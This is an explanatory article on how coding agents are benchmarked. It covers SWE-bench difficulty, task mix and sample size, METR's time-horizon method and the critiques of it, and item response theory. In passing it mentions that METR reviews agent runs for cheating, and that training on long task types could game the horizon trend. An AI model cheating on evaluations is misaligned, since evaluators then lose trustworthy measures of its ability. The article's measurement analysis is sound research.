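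A task that people judge to be quick can still be hard for agents. One example comes from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting and stores the original value separately. Saving a figure stored the doubled value, so the setting doubled each time a user saved and reloaded the figure, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers' fix changes three lines in one file, and annotators estimated that the task would take under 15 minutes. None of the 19 agents studied in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) solved it. The best agent found the right file and identified the doubling, but it tried to stop Matplotlib from doubling the setting at all by editing four other files that handle display.

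This was one of 55 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all 19 agents failed. In 12 of the 55, the reference solution makes at most ten line changes in a single file, and annotators expected each task to take under an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these 12 with 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. The reference solutions averaged 4.75 line changes in the unsolved group and 3.76 in the solved group, a difference that could be due to chance. They attribute the failures on ten of the 12 tasks to poor judgement about where or how broadly to change the code, such as treating a symptom instead of its cause. However, some of the 12 may be broken. Brand and Denain inspected 40 tasks that the top five agents had all failed and judged 14 invalid.

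Large edits can also be easy for agents. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated artificial programs in which they could vary one feature at a time. Agents stayed close to perfect even when they had to change 200 functions, because they could script the changes. They struggled when they had to compare two blocks of code, move the shared logic into a common parent and leave the real differences behind, a task that needed few edits but close reading. Accuracy fell as the blocks grew longer. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between the number of lines an agent edited and its success was only −0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

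Tasks that are harder for one group of agents are generally harder for others too. Lee and colleagues split up to 125 agent configurations into two groups in four ways, such as older against newer submissions, and ranked the 500 tasks by failure rate within each group. The rank correlations between the groups ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. The failure rates themselves are less stable because they fall as agents improve, so the percentage of agents that fail a task, such as 80%, depends on which agents were tested as much as on the task.

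### How the mix of tasks sets the score

If a share $e$ of a benchmark's tasks is easy, and an agent passes a share $p_E$ of the easy tasks and $p_H$ of the hard ones, its pass rate is

$$y = e\,p_E + (1-e)\,p_H.$$

Two invented agents show how much depends on $e$.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on easy tasks | 90% | 75% |
| Passes on hard tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Score with 80% easy and 20% hard tasks | 76% | 72% |
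| Score with 20% easy and 80% hard tasks | 34% | 63% |

Agent C's score falls by more than half when the mix of tasks changes, even though its ability stays the same. C leads D only when more than about 73% of the tasks are easy.

Real scores move just as much when the tasks change. GPT-5.2 passed 72.80% of SWE-bench Verified but 22.92% of *SWE-EVO* (2025), whose tasks each require the changes in a whole software release. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on public projects and on private code bought from startups. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nearly tied on the public tasks, at 42.7% and 41.8%, but GPT-5 led by 15.7% to 9.1% on the private ones. The private scores may be lower because the work was harder or because the models had never seen the code.

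SWE-bench Verified has a very easy mix. Brand and Denain break it down by the annotators' estimates.

| Estimated time to fix | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

An agent that passed every task of up to an hour and none of the longer ones would score about 91%. An agent could therefore have reached the best score in early 2026, 80.9%, without solving any of the longer tasks. Going from solving none of the 1-to-4-hour tasks to solving half of them would raise an agent's score by only four percentage points. The time estimates are also rough. When METR had engineers do four of the tasks marked as under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

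### Larger tasks

SWE-bench Pro excludes tasks that need changes to ten or fewer lines. Deng and colleagues point out that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two. The reference solutions in SWE-bench Pro average 107 lines across 4.1 files.

Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI. Its builders wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Handwritten verifiers check how the program behaves and do not require a particular implementation. In one task, the agent must extend a small programming language so that users can take every second or third item from a list. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from June 2026, reports that DeepSWE's solutions need about 5.5 times as much code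 as those in SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat gives SWE-bench Pro's average as 120 added lines, which implies an average of about 660 for DeepSWE.

These comparisons depend on which tasks one measures. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports average solutions of 13 lines for SWE-bench Verified, 361 for SWE-bench Pro and 730 for DeepSWE. The average DeepSWE solution is thus only about twice as long as the average SWE-bench Pro solution, but the paper used just 25 tasks from each of those two benchmarks. Averages also hide a wide range. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about software that runs AI models for users, the median solution changes 553 lines, but individual solutions change from 11 to 6,077.

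A task with fifty times as much code is not nearly fifty times as hard for an agent. GPT-5.5 passed 80.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Tan and colleagues sampled, and 70% of DeepSWE in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 fell further, from 85.2% to 58%, and went from leading GPT-5.5 to trailing it. Both sets of results used the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, but other settings may have differed.

### Predicting which tasks agents will fail

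A combination of structural features may predict a task's difficulty better than size does. Al-Haque and Johnson tested this in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), using CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of agent runs. They used 45,769 tasks from 1,553 projects, with an average of 4.8 runs per task. All the runs came from one agent, the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness. The agent passed every run on 49.8% of the tasks, no runs on 32.5%, and some runs on the other 17.7%.

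The researchers described each task with 54 features: 13 of the reference solution, 14 of the project and 27 of the prompt's wording. They trained statistical models on 80% of the tasks and tested them on the rest. The best model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.863 for separating tasks that the agent solved at least once from those it never solved. Predicting the exact pass rate was harder, and the best model explained 41% of the variation.

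Features of the solution alone gave an AUC of 0.846, features of the project alone 0.839, and wording alone 0.599. The three strongest predictors were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate edits and the average distance between edits. The typical hard task required a fix scattered across a large project. Wording mattered mostly for tasks of average difficulty, where at least one feature of the prompt was among the five biggest influences on the prediction for 70.3% of tasks, compared with 6.8% of the hardest tasks.

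Nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small, so the weak link there between edited lines and success doesn't necessarily contradict this result. A correlation with size is hard to detect when sizes vary so little. Al-Haque and Johnson also measured how scattered the edits were, and they allowed for nonlinear relationships.

Their accuracy probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. They divided tasks between training and testing without keeping each project's tasks together, and the average project supplied about 29 tasks. A feature such as the number of folders can almost identify the project, so the model can learn which projects this agent does badly on. Studies that predict difficulty for a benchmark left out of training have had more modest results. Lee and colleagues reached rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.62 between predicted and observed difficulty. In *Predicting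 Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) worked mainly from task descriptions across 17 benchmarks. They reached 0.40 when the training data included tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.23 when it did not.

### Near the floor and the ceiling

As with exam marks, equal gains in points are not equal gains in ability, and the mismatch is greatest near 0% and 100%. Krsteski and Meyer use a standard model in which an agent of ability $\theta$ passes a task of difficulty $\beta$ with probability

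$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

The curve is S-shaped, with a slope of $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so a small improvement in ability adds about five times as many percentage points at 50% as at 95%. Moving from 50% to 55% requires an ability gain of 0.20, while moving from 90% to 95%, or from 5% to 10%, requires 0.75. The exact ratios depend on this choice of curve and on all tasks being equally difficult. A benchmark with tasks of varied difficulty has a gentler curve, but it still flattens at the ends because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%.

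Choosing tasks that current models fail can also make an agent appear to improve rapidly when it has not changed. Suppose benchmark builders run agent C once on 80 easy and 20 hard tasks and keep only the tasks it fails, which on average are eight easy ones and 16 hard ones. C's score on these 24 tasks is zero by construction. But some of the failures were bad luck, so if C tries again, it should pass about 7.2 of the easy tasks and 3.2 of the hard ones, or 43% of the total. Agent D would score 65% on the same 24 tasks, although it scored lower than C on the original 100.

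The example assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones and of the other agent's. In practice, repeated attempts at the same task agree more often, as CoderForge-Preview suggests with mixed results on only 17.7% of tasks, so the rebound would usually be smaller. Builders can reduce it further by running each task several times before rejecting it. They can also avoid putting one agent at a disadvantage by filtering with models that are not part of the comparison.

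### How many tasks it takes to compare two agents

Evaluators often want to stop a benchmark early to save money. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed finished results for pairs of agents, revealing the tasks gradually in random orders. At each stage, a decision rule left the comparison unresolved unless the revealed tasks covered every group in the benchmark roughly in proportion and the same agent was ahead in at least 95% of random resamples of those tasks.

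A share of the tasks counted as large enough if the rule contradicted the full benchmark in at most 5% of cases in either direction and left at most 25% of comparisons unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 585 | 153 | 15% |
| tau-bench (serving customers) | 278 | 6 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 78 | 90% |
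| SWE-bench Lite (a smaller subset of SWE-bench) | 300 | 276 | over 95% |

With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks revealed, the rule was rarely wrong, but it left 94% of comparisons unresolved. This is partly because the rule requires coverage, and some of the benchmark's projects have very few tasks, which may not appear until later. The share of tasks needed also depends on how large a lead matters. For SWE-bench Lite, 55% of the tasks were enough to decide whether one agent led by more than five points, and 35% were enough for ten points.

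The replay takes the full benchmark's verdict as the truth, but that verdict can also be down to chance. If two agents get different results on a share $d$ of $m$ tasks, and one leads by $\Delta$, the standard error of the lead is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{m}}.$$

In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, agents with the same harness but different models had different results on 12% to 53% of tasks. If this share, $d$, is 20%, a three-point lead on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 points, so the lead could easily disappear on another 500 similar tasks.

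### Reporting by difficulty band

Al-Haque and Johnson propose sorting a benchmark's tasks by predicted difficulty and publishing separate results for each quarter. Agents C and D score 76% and 72% overall, and separate results would show a contrast between them that these averages hide. Readers could also reweight the quarters to match the work they need done.

Splitting the results by difficulty leaves a smaller sample in each band. If $d$ stays at 20%, the margin of error on the difference between two closely matched agents grows quickly as the sample shrinks.

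| Tasks compared | Number | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All of SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±3.9 points |
| One quarter of it | 125 | ±7.8 points |
| Its 1-to-4-hour tasks | about 40 | ±13.9 points |

The three tasks of over four hours are too few to support any comparison. SWE-bench Pro has the same problem, since its groups with the largest solutions contain only 20 to 30 tasks each. When Huang required coverage of every combination of project and difficulty in SWE-bench Lite, most comparisons remained unresolved even with 75% of the tasks. Difficulty bands are therefore most useful for detecting large differences, unless benchmark builders add many more hard tasks.

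The results also depend on how the bands are defined. The Matplotlib task is in the easiest band if tasks are sorted by human time or size, but in the hardest if they are sorted by how often agents fail. Quarters are also relative to one benchmark, so the hardest quarter of SWE-bench Verified could be easier than the easiest quarter of another benchmark. Lee and colleagues instead use five fixed bands of failure rate, from below 20% to 80% and above. However, tasks move into easier bands as agents improve, and the bands are comparable across benchmarks only if similar agents attempted both.

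Difficulty bands based on failures can also be circular. If the agents being compared helped define the hardest band, it will contain the tasks they happened to fail, which is the same bias that filtering produces. Structural predictions of difficulty avoid using those agents' results, but the ones from CoderForge-Preview reflect how a single agent navigates a project. SWE-bench and AppWorld publish every agent's result on every task, so readers can sort the tasks by whichever kind of difficulty matters to them.

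## Human working time as the unit

Sorting tasks into bands by human time gives a separate pass rate for each band. METR reduces these to one number, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when an agent is expected to succeed at it half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon would pass about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks, and a smaller share of longer ones. Hours are a familiar unit, and the horizon has no fixed maximum, so scores can keep rising as long as the collection includes tasks that agents fail.

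### Measuring a time horizon

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how METR measures the length of a task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

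METR then runs the agent on every task six times, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores where necessary. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of length. When $t = h$, the bracketed term is zero and the probability is 50%. The logarithms make the step from 5 to 10 minutes count the same as the step from 5 to 10 hours.

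The same curve gives the horizon for any other chance of success $p$:

$$h_p = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and $\beta$ is 0.6. The natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3. The 80% horizon is therefore 10 hours halved 2.3 times, or about 2 hours.

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
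| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 98% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The lower rows depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, explained why in a January 2026 note for METR. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no broken tasks among them. If 2% were broken, no agent could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

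The 80% horizon is read off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. An agent that improves on very long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks. In the example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.5 with the 50% horizon unchanged would cut the 80% horizon from 2 hours to about 1.5 hours. The critique *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

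The S-curve is convenient but isn't based on a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it with a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if an agent had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. On a set of mathematical programming puzzles, the two curves ranked models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. They differ more at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 10 hours, exponential decay implies an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, while the S-curve implies 2 hours.

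The 50% chance is also an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in which group could delegate far more safely than the 50% figure suggests.

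METR counts something as one task only if people could not easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, while debugging a system in which each repair reveals the next fault can be one long task.

### From one hour to 27

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with about 170 tasks. The leading model then had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) followed in January. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error.

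The trend in the new data was steeper, with a doubling time of about four months. A doubling time of $d$ months multiplies horizons by $2^{12/d}$ a year, or 3.3 times for seven months and 8 times for four. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the release, estimated recent growth at about ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

The 228 tasks soon became too easy for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. An agent's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so when an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on only a few results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026)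 reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally but concluded that her January forecast had been much too conservative.

Analysis choices also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting method. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

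#### The November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published results on harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons are therefore still growing about tenfold a year, and the predicted slowdown has not happened. On the coding and optimisation tasks that people also attempted, models usually did as well as the people or better.

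Faisal (2026), in the press article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The new level of 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days, and a model succeeds only half the time on tasks of that length.

The update also included work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

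On the design task, Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A pass/fail score would have hidden this improvement, but the formula for the time horizon requires a pass or a fail. There are also few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

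The results may be uneven because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer at once. It works less well for choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to appear. Kwa argues that any task a program can grade could also serve as training material, so a benchmark that does not overstate real performance would have to be more realistic than AI companies' training environments.

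#### Why measurement is getting harder

Measuring how long people take on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of building the tasks. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November collection are estimates. METR has therefore extended its range partly by using estimates instead of measured times for the tasks that now matter most.

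OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's data on internal work with METR-style horizons for similar models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the companies' own figures at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, so the corresponding METR-style horizons are roughly nine and six hours.

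Those longer figures are extrapolations from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, not horizons that METR measured. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete, an objection that Naam takes up. Suppose that 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible, and that on the rest an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours with $\beta$ at 0.6. To pass 80% of all tasks, it must pass 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only if they take no more than about 24 minutes. Without the impossible tasks, its 80% horizon would be 2 hours. Impossible tasks could thus account for a fivefold gap, but hardly for a gap of 33 or 41 times. The rest of the gap suggests that benchmark horizons do overstate the length of the tasks these companies can reliably hand over.

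### What a horizon does not mean

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. They often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they need to look up fewer things.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon by definition fails half the tasks of that length, so a company can't delegate every shorter task to it either. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are costly or hard to detect. The agent in the earlier example, with its 10-hour horizon, would reach that rate only on tasks of about 7 minutes. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work an agent takes over. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention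 may take a person longer. To calculate how much time a team saves, you would have to measure the hours people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing the remaining work themselves.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. It says on its page that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and because METR's tasks suit someone with no background in the project. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An experienced employee who knows the code might need much less time, so an agent that completes the task may replace much less than two hours of that employee's work.

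Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks. In software, mathematics and scientific questions, models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes that doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

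METR takes the similar growth rates as a sign that its software trend is probably not an outlier. The critique's author told readers of Transformer in a reply that the other benchmarks share the original's weaknesses, because many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and the leading AI companies train their models aggressively for all of these benchmarks. That is a good reason not to count the domains as independent confirmations, but it does not explain the differences in level between them.

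The method can fail where human time does not predict success. METR found that time may be the wrong measure for questions about videos, since an hour of footage need not make a question harder than a minute would. Kwa adds that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly follow an engineer's hours. METR's own account is more modest than the one in the critique *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, which takes METR to be hoping for an "omnibenchmark" that could compare almost any model on almost any task.

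#### Extending the trend

Forecasters use the horizon mostly for its rate of growth. Kwa considers that rate, and the date when the horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours, more important than any model's exact horizon. The original paper's extrapolation put that date in 2030. At the 3.6-month doubling time, it would come much sooner, since growing from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months.

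The past data do not show whether growth will continue at this pace. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth patterns to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. According to Kwa, changing the assumption about how growth accelerates in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

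Another post, *How to game the METR plot*, suggests that much of the trend may come from the choice of a logistic curve and the small number of long tasks. A commenter on the post replies that many other curves give the same exponential growth. The objection about the number of tasks is harder to dismiss, because a company that trained its model on the kinds of job that make up the longest tasks could greatly raise the model's horizon by passing a few more of them.

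A very long horizon would be hard to interpret even with perfect data. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require people to work together. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. METR can't answer this from its data because none of its tasks have an agent consult a person along the way.

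### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

The time horizon depends on tasks getting harder for agents by about the same amount each time their length doubles. Some tasks don't fit this pattern, such as the small Matplotlib fix that no agent found, but METR only needs it to hold on average.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Their simpler analysis replaces the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve $f$:

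$$\ln\frac{P_j(t)}{1-P_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ represents the ability of model $j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve may rise steeply or stay flat, but it can't fall, and all the models share it. If $f$ is a straight line, this becomes METR's formula with one slope for all models.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for agents. If the straight line held, with $\beta$ at 0.6, an agent that passes half of all 3-minute tasks would pass only about 12% of 30-minute tasks. Under the fitted curve, its two pass rates would be almost the same.

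A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look equal on METR's chart. Horizons in the flat region are also hard to estimate, because the agent's success rate stays close to 50% across a wide range of task lengths and a few extra passes can move the crossing point a long way. For some models, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

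To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of related tasks and predicted each group of families from the others. Both their simpler analysis and a fuller one, which gives every task its own difficulty, outperformed the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction matters more for the history of the trend than for current models, whose horizons are far above the flat region. They do not dispute the exponential growth, since neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to calculate horizons.

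In the reanalysis, the researchers also rescaled the ability scores $\alpha_j$ from their fuller analysis. On a logarithmic scale, the rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the corrected time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on this collection of tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong, but it remains unclear whether a doubled horizon means doubled capability.

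Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that METR measured human time well. They also warn that the nearly straight relationship may not continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data. Difficulty could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise sharply. Longer tasks in a newer collection would need the same test. That test will be weaker if most of the human times are estimates, since a flat stretch could then come from bad estimates of how long people take rather than anything about the agents.

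### Whose time counts

Every agent's horizon depends on which people are timed. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, METR recruits mainly through its staff's professional networks. Candidates need a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities or more than three years of relevant experience, and they must pass a qualification task. They average about five years of experience. Kwa acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If METR timed faster people, the same tasks would count as shorter, and every agent's horizon would fall even though its results stayed the same.

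How long a task takes a person depends as much on background knowledge as on general skill. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's work, gives the example of speeding up a program with a graphics processor. Someone who knew the code might finish sooner, and someone who had never programmed such a processor would need longer. METR accepts on its page that its times probably overstate what an expert would need, because the people it times know much less about the task than someone who does similar work every day.

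METR leaves failed human attempts out of a task's length, which has the opposite effect. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after eight, the recorded length is two hours, although the third attempt is evidence that the task can take much longer. Kwa defends this choice by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He agrees that measured lengths would increase if a failed attempt counted as proof that the task takes longer than the time spent on it.

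People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a very long task might already match a skilled person. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore compares agents with human success rates at each task length, and argues that METR's fixed percentages, such as 50%, understate how quickly agents are approaching human performance. The author concedes that the resulting horizons are quite sensitive to the human data, which are thin for long tasks, and the absurd figure in the title shows this weakness.

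METR had no reliable human time for some tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task, and that for 29% of the tasks (about 66 of the 228), too few attempts succeeded or the times were otherwise unusable. Kwa argues that random errors in individual times have little effect on the trend because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. But he passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks lack human times. A consistent error in the estimates for those tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

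*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measured how much these problems affect the final results by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the analysis.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Margins of error widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 up or down |

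With an error of the last kind, a 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because making every human time too short by the same factor shortens every model's horizon by that factor too, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. Measuring how horizons grow over time is therefore much safer than comparing one horizon with the length of a real job.

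This protection disappears if the error changes with the length of the task. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short and progress too slow, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened. Estimated times could err in either direction. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for 27-hour ones. Growth from 1 to 27 hours would then really be from 1 to 13.5, which is 3.8 doublings instead of 4.8, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 4.6. If the long times were instead half what they should be, the doubling time would be about 3 months.

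## Ability scales fitted to benchmark results

Timing people is expensive, and most of the human times for METR's newest tasks are estimates. Item response theory doesn't need human times. It uses a table of which agents passed which tasks to estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every agent together. Psychologists developed the method for exams, partly to compare candidates who had taken different tests. AI evaluators have the same problem, because hardly anyone tests every model on every benchmark.

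### From passes to abilities

The simplest version, the Rasch model, is the S-shaped curve that explains why scores flatten near 0% and 100%. It is easier to use in another form, where $P$ is the chance that an agent of ability $\theta$ passes a task of difficulty $b$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b.$$

The fraction $P/(1-P)$ is the odds of passing. An agent passes half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds by about 2.7 on every task. The gap in ability between two agents is therefore the same whichever tasks are used to measure it, as long as the tasks fit the curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that Elo ratings in chess use the same equation in different units, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty.

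A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded results most likely. If every agent attempted every task, the fitted abilities are in the same order as the pass rates, because in the Rasch model an agent's fitted ability then depends only on how many tasks it passed. The method is more useful when agents have taken different tests, as in this invented example.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
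|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 50% | not tested |
| Agent F | not tested | 50% |
| Agent G | 73% | 27% |

The fit treats each benchmark as a single task and each score as $P$. Agent G's log-odds are +1 on Benchmark 1 and −1 on Benchmark 2, so Benchmark 2 is 2 units harder. E scored 50% on Benchmark 1 and F scored 50% on Benchmark 2, so each agent's ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. F is therefore 2 units ahead of E, although they had no test in common. The fit also predicts that F would score 88% on Benchmark 1 and E would score 12% on Benchmark 2.

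All of this depends on G. If G's developer had trained it heavily for Benchmark 1, Benchmark 2 would look harder than it is, and the scale would overstate F's ability.

### Adding discrimination

Some tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply than others do. The two-parameter model gives each task a discrimination $a_j$ as well as a difficulty:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

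With a discrimination of 2, an agent's chance of passing rises from 10% to 90% over 2.2 units of ability, compared with 8.8 units for a discrimination of 0.5. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for whole benchmarks. A thousand questions of similar difficulty detect small differences between models, but only over a narrow range of ability, while the same number of questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range less precisely.

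Sharply discriminating tasks count for more in an agent's estimated ability, so two agents with the same pass rate can have different estimated abilities. Unlike in the Rasch model, the effect of one more unit of ability varies by task. It multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 on the sharper task and by 1.6 on the other.

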